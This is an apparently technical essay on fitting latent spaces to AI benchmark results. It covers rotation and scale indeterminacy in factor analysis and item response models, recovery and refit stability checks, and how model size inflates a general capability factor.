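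On BIG-Bench Hard, the first principal component of the question positions correlates with difficulty at about 0.46. Among questions of similar difficulty, task type still accounts for about 54% of the variation on a rank-based measure, so the space reflects more than difficulty. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of task-specific reasoning patterns. However, the tasks also differ in answer format. The last token may be an option letter in one task and a word or number in another, so a hidden state taken there could group the questions by format even if the reasoning were the same.

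## What the data can and cannot determine about a latent space

Two latent spaces can fit a response matrix equally well but describe the AI models differently. Collecting more results of the same kind does not show which space is right, because both predict the same results. The number of spaces that fit equally well depends on the curves the analyst allows. With straight lines, the data do not determine the direction of the axes. With a single S-shaped curve, they do not determine the units. With a flexible network, they can determine almost nothing about the space beyond its predictions.

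### Rotated axes

Suppose two uncorrelated skills, maths and language, underlie four tests. The table gives each test's loadings on the two skills, followed by its loadings after a 45° rotation of the axes.

| Test | Maths skill | Language skill | General level | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Translation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
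| Summarising | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

"Two skills" and "one general level plus a contrast" (the rotated axes) fit the data equally well because they give the same correlations between tests. When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For algebra and geometry, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64 with the two skills and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 with the rotated axes. For algebra and translation, it is 0 with the skills and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 with the rotated axes. An AI model one unit above average in both skills has a general level of 1.41 and a contrast of 0, while a model one unit above average in maths and one unit below in language has a general level of 0 and a contrast of 1.41.

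As with a linear autoencoder, the analyst can replace the loadings Λ with ΛT and the factors f with T⁻¹f, for any invertible matrix T, without changing the fit. If the factors must be uncorrelated with variance 1, T has to be a rotation, possibly with a reversed axis. If the factors may correlate, T can also stretch the space and change the angles between the axes.

The rotated version has a general factor in the usual sense, because every test loads positively on it, but the maths tests do not correlate with the language tests. Positive loadings on a factor are therefore weak evidence of anything general unless the tests themselves correlate.

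Analysts often choose a rotation by a fixed rule. *Varimax*, which Kaiser published in 1958, makes the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible. Here it would select the two skills, whose squared loadings are 0.64 and 0, over the rotated axes, whose squared loadings are all 0.32. This makes the factors easy to name, but varimax would select the same two skills even if a general level and a contrast had produced the scores.

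Evidence for a particular rotation has to come from outside the correlations. An analyst who believes that algebra requires no language skill and translation requires no maths can set those two loadings to zero in advance. If the factors' variances are also fixed at 1, the solution is determined except for the factors' signs. But a suitable change of axes gives any two-factor solution these two zeros, so the fit cannot show whether the analyst's beliefs are true. Only additional zeros, such as one for geometry, can make the fit worse.

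Four tests are also too few to determine the loadings themselves. Algebra and geometry would correlate at 0.64 with loadings of 0.8 and 0.8, but also with loadings of 0.9 and 0.71. A third maths test would determine them. In the earlier example of three tests with correlations of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, the first test's squared loading must be 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a general condition from Anderson and Rubin (1956). Whichever test is removed, the rest must still contain two separate groups that each involve all K factors. This condition requires at least 2K + 1 tests and determines the loadings only up to rotation. Factors that rest on two benchmarks are therefore fragile.

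### Factor values that the scores leave open

Even when the loadings are known, the scores do not determine each AI model's factor values. In the example, each model's four scores come from two factors and four unique parts, so the analyst has four equations for six unknowns. The usual estimate of a factor is a weighted sum of the scores, and the part of the factor it leaves out is uncorrelated with every test. Adding this part to the estimate or subtracting it gives two sets of values that satisfy the factor model equally well. Psychologists call this *factor-score indeterminacy*.

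Guttman showed in 1955 how far apart two valid sets can be. If ρ is the correlation between a factor and its estimate, the lowest possible correlation between the sets is 2ρ² − 1. For a factor on which n tests each have a loading of λ,

ρ² = nλ²/(1 − λ² + nλ²)

For the maths skill in the example, ρ² is 0.78, so the correlation between two valid sets of maths values could be as low as 0.56. With loadings of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the minimum correlation is −0.2, and a model that ranks high in one set could rank low in the other. Ten tests with loadings of 0.8 raise the minimum to 0.89. Adding tests therefore reduces indeterminacy, but it does not narrow the choice of rotation. PCA avoids indeterminacy because it defines each component as a weighted sum of the scores.

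### The units of a single ability

When a model has only one ability dimension, there is no rotation to resolve, but the data still don't determine the scale's zero, unit or sign. Analysts set the zero and unit by convention, as Epoch AI does for the Epoch Capabilities Index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, notes that GPT-5's value on that index was first 2.7 and is now 150. Analysts also have to choose the sign, because reversing the signs of every ability, difficulty and discrimination in the two-parameter model changes no probability.

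Changes of zero and unit keep the relative sizes of the gaps between AI models. If model B is halfway between A and C on one scale, it is halfway on the others too. The essay also makes the point, noted earlier for the index, that even these relative sizes come from the assumed curve. The Rasch model, P = σ(θ − b), gives a simple example. Let s = e^θ be a model's strength and t = e^b a question's resistance. The same formula is then

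P = s/(s + t)

Three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Progress from one model to the next is steady on the ability scale and accelerates on the strength scale, yet both scales give the same chance of success on every question. Double cancellation, the check described earlier, can show that some scale exists on which the odds depend on a difference, but not that this scale measures capability better than one on which they depend on a ratio.

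The essay also describes how an analyst could mistake slowing progress for steady progress if each new benchmark distinguishes models over a narrower range of ability. An item response model can separate the slowdown from the narrowing only if the curve relating score to ability has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the analyst is left with *Mokken scaling*, which requires only that each curve rises and determines only the order of the models.

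According to the essay, the choice of curve is a fairly minor problem in practice, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with models' plain rank order. But two measures can correlate this strongly and still show very different trends. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the numbers rise steadily and the squares accelerate.

### Two identifiability theorems

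With enough assumptions, the data determine even the units. Xu and colleagues jointly analyse whether an AI model answered correctly and how much reasoning text it wrote first. Each model has an *ability* θ and a *speed*, which is lower when it writes more. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(aθ + b), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The logarithm of the text's length is normally distributed, with a mean that falls as speed rises. Across models, ability and speed are jointly normal, with means of 0, variances of 1 and an unknown correlation ρ.

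Xu and colleagues prove that only one set of question parameters and one value of ρ can produce a given distribution of results if at least three questions depend on ability, at least three depend on speed, and the discriminations for each have a positive sum. Three questions are needed for the same reason that three maths tests were needed in the linear case, and the positive sums determine the signs. The assumed means and variances set the zero and unit, and the assumed curves set the spacing.

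The theorem does not establish what "ability" means. Xu and colleagues applied the statistical model to 138 sets of results from language models on four maths benchmarks and found strongly negative values of ρ, so language models with higher ability tend to write longer reasoning. Suppose ρ is −0.8, the value in their simulations. A language model one unit slower than average then has an expected ability of 0.8 before the analyst sees any of its answers, and one that is one unit faster has an expected ability of −0.8. Two language models with identical answers can therefore receive different ability estimates. The difference shrinks as the number of questions grows, but two of the hardest benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and ρ is more negative on the harder benchmarks.

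*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem for the logistic model P = σ(aθ + b), where θ is ability, a is a question's discrimination and b is its easiness. According to the theorem, the probabilities determine the rank order of the abilities, of the discriminations and of the easiness values if the abilities are not all equal, no discrimination is negative and at least one is positive.

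The conclusion holds for abilities and discriminations, but the order of easiness also depends on where the analyst puts zero on the ability scale. For example, if one question has discrimination a = 1 and easiness b = 0, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5, the second appears easier. Adding 1 to every ability and subtracting a from each b changes no probability, but the easiness values become −1 and −1.5, so the first question now appears easier. This happens because b describes the chances of a model with ability 0, and the two questions' curves cross. The ability needed for an even chance, −b/a, keeps its order, changing from 0 and −0.25 to 1 and 0.75.

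Qu and colleagues prove their theorem for only one ability and leave the rotation of several abilities to future work. Both theorems also concern the exact distribution of results, which a table with one pass or fail per model and question only approximates.

### Almost anything goes with a flexible network

Let f be an encoder and g a decoder, so that g(f(x)) is the estimate of an AI model's results x. For any invertible function h, the analyst can apply h after the encoder and undo it before the decoder:

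g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

The new encoder h∘f and the new decoder g∘h⁻¹ give exactly the same estimates as the old pair, but every model may have moved.

Suppose, for example, that h rotates each point of a two-dimensional space about the origin by 45° for every unit of distance from it. Three models at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0) move to about (0.71, 0.71), (0, 2) and (−4, 0). The models now lie on a spiral instead of a straight line, their order on the first axis has reversed, and the distance between the first two has grown from 1 to about 1.5.

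The prior in a variational autoencoder does not prevent this. The twist only moves points around circles, so it leaves a two-dimensional bell curve with equal spread in all directions unchanged. Restricting the decoder helps. If it has a single layer and the questions' weights span the latent space, h must be linear, so only the rotation problem remains.

Requiring the latent variables to be independent is not enough to identify them either. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999) shows how to construct independent variables from almost any data. If models have continuous scores in maths and coding, the first variable can be a model's percentile in maths, and the second its percentile in coding among models with the same maths score. These variables are independent, and together they can be used to recover both scores. Starting with coding gives a different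 pair with the same properties. Neither pair has to be related to the causes of the scores.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result for encoders meant to give each real property its own axis. For any prior with two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new axis depend on all the old ones. An encoder can therefore separate the properties only with the help of assumptions built into the network or additional information. They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven image data sets, and found that the random starting point and the training settings affected the separation of properties more than the choice of method did.

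### Additional information that restores the axes

One source of such information is an *auxiliary variable*, something known about each case apart from its results, such as a date or a group label. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) let the prior differ between groups while the decoder stays the same. The same transformation h must then preserve every group's distribution. The twist leaves a round cloud unchanged but would distort a cloud stretched along one axis.

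The theorem requires the latent variables to be independent within each group and the decoder never to give two positions the same noise-free results. If n variables follow bell curves whose means and variances differ between groups, it also requires 2n + 1 suitably different groups, so three variables require seven. When these conditions hold, the data determine each variable up to its order in the list and a separate change of scale, which may be nonlinear.

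*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) lowers the requirement by recovering only selected properties, called concepts. Each concept is a direction in the latent space, and some of the data sets are filtered using noisy readings of the concepts. A set of mostly dark red objects, for example, helps to recover colour. Under mild assumptions, n + 2 data sets are enough to recover n concepts, however many other dimensions the latent space has. Each concept's value is determined up to a shift and a change of unit, even if the mapping from latent space to data is highly nonlinear. To use this on AI models, an evaluator would need groups selected for, say, a greater tendency to refuse, and so would need a way to recognise refusal beforehand.

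### Base models as a source of information

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, group AI models by *base model*, the pre-trained model that developers fine-tuned to make them. They apply the idea to six benchmarks on the public Open LLM Leaderboard. Their model of the scores has two parts:

scores = G × capabilities
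capability = weighted sum of earlier capabilities + independent source

The matrix G and the order of the capabilities are the same for every base model, but the weights may differ.

The method starts with *independent component analysis*, which can find a rotation that correlations cannot. Suppose two independent skills are spread evenly, so that the AI models fill a square. A 45° rotation turns the square into a diamond. The rotated axes are uncorrelated but not independent, because a model with the most extreme value on one axis must be at zero on the other. Independent component analysis uses this dependence to find the original axes. It can't do so if the skills follow bell curves, because the models then form a round cloud that looks the same at every rotation.

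Jin and colleagues run this analysis separately for each base model, then look for the capabilities and the order that best fit all the base models together. They derive three capabilities from four base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). They interpret these capabilities as general problem-solving, instruction following and advanced mathematics, with each influencing the next.

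Even if all the assumptions hold, the data determine only the general capability on its own, up to its unit. The second capability may contain any amount of the first, and the third any amount of the first two. This freedom affects the causal weights. For Llama-3-8B, the published equation is

z₂ = 2.76z₁ + 24ε₂

Here z₁ is general capability, z₂ is instruction following and ε₂ is an independent source. The published weights for the effect of z₁ on z₂ are 2.76 in Llama-3-8B and 1.52, 2.00 and 1.70 in the other three base models. If an analyst defined the second capability as z₂ − 2.76z₁ instead, the fit would be identical, but general capability would have no effect on the second capability in Llama-3-8B and a negative effect in the other three. Only the differences between the base models' weights would stay the same.

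Jin and colleagues choose one version by subtracting earlier capabilities so that each capability matches some benchmark as closely as possible. In a study of stories written by language models, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) similarly chooses among equivalent solutions by comparing them with known proxies. Jin and colleagues' names for the capabilities thus come from the benchmarks. The third capability is almost exactly the score on the hardest MATH problems. The second gives a weight of 0.93 to IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, but also 0.77 to MATH. Since both capabilities contain the MATH score, a positive link between them is weak evidence that instruction following helps mathematics.

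The assumption of a common G has limited support. Jin and colleagues compared the main three-dimensional subspaces for eight base models. Five were nearly the same, but those for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were clearly different. Models must share a subspace to share G, but sharing one is not enough, because different axes can span the same subspace. Jin and colleagues also left out Qwen2-7B, one of the five, because the causal model fitted best without it. Choosing base models by their fit makes the fit look better than it would on a fresh set. The estimated relations between capabilities and benchmarks are also poor for some of the other base models.

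An experiment gives more direct evidence. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's instructions and measured the changes.

| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

For the first three, combining the published weights with the changes on all six benchmarks gives expected MATH gains of roughly 9, 11 and 12 percentage points. The actual gains were 0, 5 and 3. Jin and colleagues regard the results as support for the link from instruction following to mathematics. They also cite developers' instruction-tuned versions, which improved more but had other training as well. The small gains may not count against the causal model, because training directly on IFEval may have raised its score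 more than it improved instruction following. If so, the experiment changed something other than the intended capability, and its results are weak evidence for or against the causal model.

The project web page for *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes a repeat of the analysis that adds two smaller base models. The second and third capabilities kept their meanings, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. That change is awkward because the first capability is the only one that the theory determines without any mixing. The method still improves on plain factor analysis by making its assumptions explicit enough to check, but these checks do not establish the proposed order of capabilities.

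### What all equally good versions share

The table lists what stays the same under each kind of change. For linear methods, the subspace is the set of score patterns that the latent space can reproduce.

| Allowed change | Stays the same | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Predictions, subspace, distances between models | Models' order on an axis |
| Any invertible linear change | Predictions, subspace, which models lie on a straight line | Distances, order on an axis |
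| Increasing stretch of a single ability | Predictions, rank order | Relative sizes of gaps |
| Any continuous invertible change | Predictions, number of dimensions, which models share a position | Distances, straight lines, order on an axis |

If the latent positions change, the predictions will change too unless the decoder or the question parameters change to match. An evaluator who wants to compare AI models can measure the distance between their predicted results on a fixed set of questions. That distance is the same in every equally good version of the space, whereas the distance between latent positions may depend on the training run.

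A single axis can lose its meaning under any transformation that mixes dimensions. An evaluator can instead use the data to define a direction, as Yao and colleagues did when they built an "arithmetic" direction from maths questions. If the whole space rotates, this direction rotates with it, and every model keeps the same position along it. The direction's meaning depends on which questions the evaluator counted as maths.

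## Recovery of known values and stability across refits

Even when the data determine a latent space in principle, a method may fail to recover it from a dataset of realistic size. Only simulation can check this directly, because the researcher generates the answers from known latent values. For real AI models the true values are unknown, so the closest substitute is to repeat the analysis under slightly different conditions and see whether the results agree.

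### How a recovery study works

The researcher draws true values for the abilities and question parameters, calculates each simulated test-taker's chance of passing each question, and randomly generates passes and fails from those chances. The researcher then applies each method to the same table of results, puts its estimates on the scale of the true values, and measures the error. The process is repeated many times to average out random variation.

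*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses a common variant of the recovery check. Its test-takers are language models that grade short answers, and its items are the answers they grade. The paper fits a one-parameter model to the real grading results, treats the fitted values as the truth, generates a new table from them and fits the model again. The artificial table therefore resembles the real one in size and difficulty. But because the one-parameter model generated the table, the check cannot reveal whether that model is wrong for the real results.

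The paper aligns the two sets of values by matching their means and standard deviations. Suppose three graders have true abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the estimates are 4, 5 and 9. Subtracting the estimates' mean of 6 and scaling the differences to the true standard deviation gives −0.76, −0.38 and 1.13. The root-mean-square error falls from 6.2 to 0.27, while the correlation with the true values stays at 0.94.

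After this alignment, the root-mean-square error always equals s√(2(1 − r)), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and r is the correlation, so reporting the error alongside the correlation adds little. The alignment also hides errors in scale. A method that estimated every gap between AI models at half its true size would get a perfect score.

### Few models and many questions

With a discrimination of 1, a question's difficulty estimated from N AI models has a standard error of at least 2/√N, a minimum reached when every model's ability matches the question's difficulty. By the same reasoning, an ability estimated from n questions has a standard error of at least 2/√n. For the matrix of 48 models by 12,257 MMLU-Pro questions, these minimums are 0.29 for a difficulty and 0.02 for an ability. Such a matrix can place the models precisely but gives only a rough estimate of any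 one question's difficulty.

Simulations in psychometrics often use tables of a very different shape, with many more subjects than items. Milano, Casella and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of Variational Autoencoders for Modeling Nonlinear Relationships*, simulated 1,000 subjects and eight items. Xu and colleagues simulated up to 500 test-takers and 50 questions to check their joint model of accuracy and reasoning length, and found that errors in the question parameters fell as they added test-takers. The table below compares these sizes with some from AI evaluation.

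| Data | Subjects or AI models | Items | Subjects or models per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milano and colleagues, simulated | 1,000 | 8 | 125 |
| Xu and colleagues, simulated | 100, 200 or 500 | 50 | 2 to 10 |
| Xie and colleagues, MMLU | 4,272 | 13,232 | 0.3 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 192 | Over 5,000 | Under 0.04 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 36,054 | 0.003 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 41,871 | 0.0003 |

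*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined how this mismatch affects item response models. The study derived question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, because real AI models' abilities may be skewed or clustered rather than bell-shaped. It then simulated response matrices under three common item response models and compared four estimators across 18,000 conditions.

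Two of the estimators, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo (which explores plausible parameter values by random steps), have long been standard for tests of people. The other two, variational inference and the neural estimator PSN-IRT, suit larger tables. Jiang and colleagues examined whether each method could finish and how reliable its rankings, predicted scores and question parameters were.

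Classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators can handle these benchmarks, but may give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. This is a problem for AI evaluation, where benchmarks large enough to need a scalable estimator often have results for only a few models.

Rankings suffer even when every AI system has answered thousands of questions, probably because the item response models other than the one-parameter model weight each answer by the question's estimated discrimination. If there are only a dozen answers per question to estimate it from, the weights are mostly noise, and they depend on the answers of the same systems that the analyst wants to rank.

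*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a failed fit of the two-parameter model to 15 language models, far fewer than the classical recommendation of at least 200 test-takers. The fit had not converged after two million function evaluations. A penalty kept the discriminations moderate, with a mean of 0.67 and a maximum of 1.70, but the abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. The failure was not visible in the ranking, which still had a correlation of 0.986 with the reference order, the value that results from swapping four pairs of neighbours among 15 models.

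The paper's one-parameter fit preserved the ranking perfectly, and the paper counts this as a successful validation check. But the check could not have failed if all the language models answered the same questions, because the one-parameter model then has to rank them by the number they passed.

Slower methods are not always better, even when they finish. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, compared maximum likelihood with a modern form of Markov chain Monte Carlo on real answers. Maximum likelihood predicted held-out answers as well or slightly better, with far less computation. The paper suggests that sampling is difficult with so many parameters. The true abilities are unknown, so the comparison cannot show which method recovers them better.

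### Autoencoders against factor analysis

Milano and colleagues compared a small variational autoencoder with linear factor analysis. Each linear item was 0.8 times the factor plus noise, while the curved items followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each method's estimates of the factor, which had a standard deviation of 1.

| Factors | Curved items per factor (of 8) | Factor analysis | Variational autoencoder |
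|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

With straight lines, factor analysis is slightly more accurate. With four curved items, its error is more than double the autoencoder's.

Much of that loss was avoidable, because the four curved items made factor analysis less accurate. The paper gives the noise a variance of 0.20, at which the factor would account for 76% of a linear item's variance. The fitted factor accounts for 95%, close to the 94% expected if 0.20 was the standard deviation instead. With that little noise, an analyst who dropped the curved items could estimate a single factor from the other four with an error of about 0.12, lower than either method achieved with all eight. Even with the stated variance, the error would be 0.27.

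The comparison also leaves out older methods that use an S-shaped curve, such as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It shows that assuming straight lines causes errors, but not that a neural network is needed to avoid them. Milano and colleagues also applied both methods to a personality scale completed by 589 teachers, and the autoencoder fitted curved relationships for several items. They infer from the simulations that these curves are probably real. This inference is weaker than the simulation result because the teachers answered on a five-point scale, while the simulated scores were continuous.

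Urban and Bauer (2020) made a fairer comparison in *A Deep Learning Algorithm for High-Dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* by fitting the same item response model with both the neural and the established estimators. Their *importance-weighted autoencoder* averages over several sampled positions for each test-taker, which brings the training objective closer to the marginal likelihood. In the earlier example of model A, an encoder that ignored the answers had an objective of −3.33, against an exact value of −3.05. Averaging over two samples raises the objective to −3.15.

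In Urban and Bauer's simulations, the estimates became more accurate with more test-takers or more samples, although some bias remained in the questions' intercepts (their easiness) and in the correlations between factors. Otherwise the estimates were similar to those from joint estimation and from a widely used marginal maximum likelihood method, and they took less time to compute than the latter. A trained encoder can therefore recover an item response model about as well as the older methods, but its main advantage is speed. Urban and Bauer wanted that speed for problems with more than ten factors and 10,000 test-takers, and few AI datasets have nearly that many rows.

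Other work on variational methods uses similarly large human datasets. Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Item Response Theory*, report better fit and better prediction of missing answers on five of them. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) uses responses from the PISA school assessments, the language-learning service Duolingo and the grading service Gradescope. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, which had only 12 AI models, the same variational method, VIBO, predicted held-out answers no better than maximum likelihood. Ma, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *A Note on Improving Variational Estimation for Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, report that variational estimates of discriminations can be biased when the analyst specifies in advance which questions measure which abilities, and propose importance weighting as a correction.

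### Aligning several dimensions

With several dimensions, two runs may find the same solution and still look unrelated. Suppose that they give these loadings for four tests.

| Test | Run 1, factor 1 | Run 1, factor 2 | Run 2, factor 1 | Run 2, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Translation | 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Summarising | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

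Urban and Bauer's procedure begins by rotating every solution with the same rule. It then reverses any factor whose loadings have a negative sum, and reorders the factors to match a reference run as closely as possible. Here, the analyst would reverse run 2's first factor and swap it with the second. The final step compares matching columns λ and μ by *Tucker's congruence coefficient*:

Σλμ / √(Σλ² × Σμ²)

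The coefficient for the two columns labelled "factor 1" is 0.07 before alignment. After alignment, each matched pair has a coefficient of 0.99. Urban and Bauer regard solutions as equivalent if the coefficient is above 0.98.

That threshold is too lenient for a battery with a large general factor, because Tucker's coefficient does not subtract the average loading. For example, the loading columns (0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8) have a coefficient of 0.99, although the tests with the highest loadings in one have the lowest in the other and the ordinary correlation is −1. When all the loadings are positive, an analyst should check the correlation too.

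Aligning two sets of positions can also make them appear to agree when they are unrelated. If the analyst can apply any linear transformation to one set of K-dimensional positions for N models, the transformed positions will explain, on average, K/(N − 1) of the variance in a second set, even if both sets are random. For five dimensions and 12 models, this is 45%. JE-IRT, the geometric encoder described earlier, used up to about 256 dimensions for 112 models. With that many dimensions, a linear transformation could match almost any two sets of positions perfectly. The analyst can guard against this by fitting the transformation on some of the AI models and measuring agreement on the rest.

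Separate training runs of an encoder with a flexible decoder may produce latent spaces that differ by a nonlinear transformation, which linear alignment cannot undo, so it is safer to compare the runs' predictions.

### Refitting real data

The easiest check is to train again with a new *random seed*, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the data. This detects when training stops at different solutions and when the data leave some dimensions undetermined. Urban and Bauer's encoder passed this check on real data, giving results consistent with psychological theory from several random starts. PCA always returns the same axes from the same table, so its agreement across seeds is not evidence in its favour.

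Splitting the questions into two halves tests whether the models' positions depend on the particular questions. If ability estimates from the two halves correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the reliability of the full battery. A correlation of 0.80 gives a reliability of 0.89. Random halves contain questions from the same benchmarks, so assigning each benchmark entirely to one half is a stricter test.

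Zhou and colleagues' test of PSN-IRT shows how easy a split-half check can be to pass. Four of their 12 models were added because they were weaker than the other eight. Of the 66 pairs, 32 therefore compare a strong model with a weak one, and almost any method will put those in the same order in both halves. A method that ordered these pairs correctly and the others at random would still have an average Kendall's τ of 0.48.

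The check exposed one weak design that predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed. When Zhou and colleagues replaced PSN-IRT's network with a graph neural network, which shares information between linked models and questions, accuracy on held-out answers barely changed, from 80.0% to 79.3%. But τ fell from 1.00 to 0.73, which means the two halves gave opposite orders for nine pairs.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained PSN-IRT on random subsets of the questions and compared the questions' parameters with those from the full set.

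| Share of questions | Correlation of difficulties | Correlation of discriminations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.74 |

They interpret these figures as evidence of stability, but I think the figures are rather low. Each question's parameters are estimated from at most 12 answers, and those answers come from the same models in both fits. Even the smallest subset has more than 12,000 questions for placing the models. Agreement on difficulty is also lower with half the questions than with 30%, which suggests that variation between training runs matters more than the amount of data. Repeating the fits with several seeds at each subset size would settle this.

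Splitting the AI models into two halves and refitting on each tests whether the questions' parameters and loadings are stable, but few batteries include enough models to do this well. With 48 models, each half has 24, so each estimated difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.41. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, estimates from the two halves can correlate at no more than about 0.86. With 12 models in total, the limit is 0.60. Poor agreement may therefore mean only that the halves are too small. Near-copies of one model also need to go into the same half, or the two halves will agree simply because they share a model family.

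The analyst should also fit models with one more and one fewer dimension to see which dimensions reappear. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) tried 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and chose five based on held-out prediction, simplicity and interpretability. It did not try four or six, the two most informative comparisons for judging whether the five dimensions are stable. Held-out prediction may also be a poor way to choose the number of dimensions. Urban and Bauer found that five-fold cross-validation and an information criterion both performed badly as the sample grew, so they instead looked for a bend in a plot of held-out fit.

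Each refit should change only one thing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits item response models to 53 response matrices from multilingual benchmarks, using variational inference for the one-parameter model and a different estimator for the two- and three-parameter models. A disagreement between the one- and two-parameter results could therefore come from the response curve or the estimator. Fitting the same model with both estimators would separate the two effects.

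### Stable but wrong

Suppose a battery's total score depends equally on mathematical skill and on following a strict answer format, two independent traits that each contribute a variance of 0.5. If random error adds a variance of 0.1 to each half of the battery, the halves correlate at 0.91 with each other, but their average correlates at only 0.69 with mathematical skill. Adding questions of the same kind raises the correlation between the halves towards 1, but the correlation with mathematical skill cannot exceed 0.71.

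False dimensions can be as stable as real ones. In the earlier example of easy, medium and hard tests, a single ability produced a second principal component without any noise. Any half of the tests with the same mix of difficulties would reproduce it, and a larger sample would make it more stable. Posterior collapse on every dimension also gives stable results, because the encoder then assigns all AI models the same position on every run.

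To test stability, researchers can reuse the simulated data from the earlier check for difficulty factors, which have only one ability, and put them through the same refits as the real data. If a second dimension is as stable in the simulated data as in the real data, its stability is not evidence of a second ability.

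## How the choice of models shapes the dimensions

A latent dimension describes how the models in a sample differ. If every model in the sample writes perfect English, they will all get the same score on a grammar test, and no method can find a grammar dimension in those scores. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative to factor analysis, points out that a capability most models lack will also go undetected. A dimension can therefore appear when an analyst adds newer models, even though the older ones have not changed.

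In many samples, the models differ most in size, usually measured by the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and this difference alone can create a dimension.

### How size links unrelated skills

Suppose that skill in maths and skill in language are unrelated among models of the same size, but that larger models are better at both.

| Size | Maths and language scores of four models | Correlation |
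|---|---|---|
| Small | (25, 25), (25, 35), (35, 25), (35, 35) | 0 |
| Large | (65, 65), (65, 75), (75, 65), (75, 75) | 0 |

Across all eight models, each score has a variance of 425, of which 400 comes from the gap between large and small models and 25 from differences among models of the same size. The covariance between the two scores is 400, all of it from the gap, so their correlation is 400/425, or 0.94. The first principal component is each model's average score. It explains 97% of the variance and separates the large models from the small ones.

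The correlation depends on which model sizes the analyst includes. If the small models averaged 45 and the large ones 55, with the same differences within each size, the correlation would be 0.50.

Changing the method does not solve the problem, because with factor analysis, an item response model or a trained encoder, the best single number for describing each model here is roughly a measure of its size.

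### Size and the general factor

In his Oxford master's thesis, Kearns examined how much of the general factor in AI benchmarks comes from model size. He analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. His items were 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

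The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a scaling law to each subtask, using an S-shaped curve that starts at the chance score and rises with the logarithm of model size. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. When Kearns subtracted the predicted scores and correlated the remainders, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Size accounts for roughly half of the original correlation if it explains the same share R of the variance in every subtask. Under that assumption, the raw correlation is R + 0.48(1 − R), which equals the actual figure of 0.64 when R is 0.31. Size alone would then produce an average correlation of about 0.31.

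The other half could come from a general ability or from aspects of scale that parameter count misses, such as the amount of training data. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 are nearly the same size, but Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on over 15 trillion.

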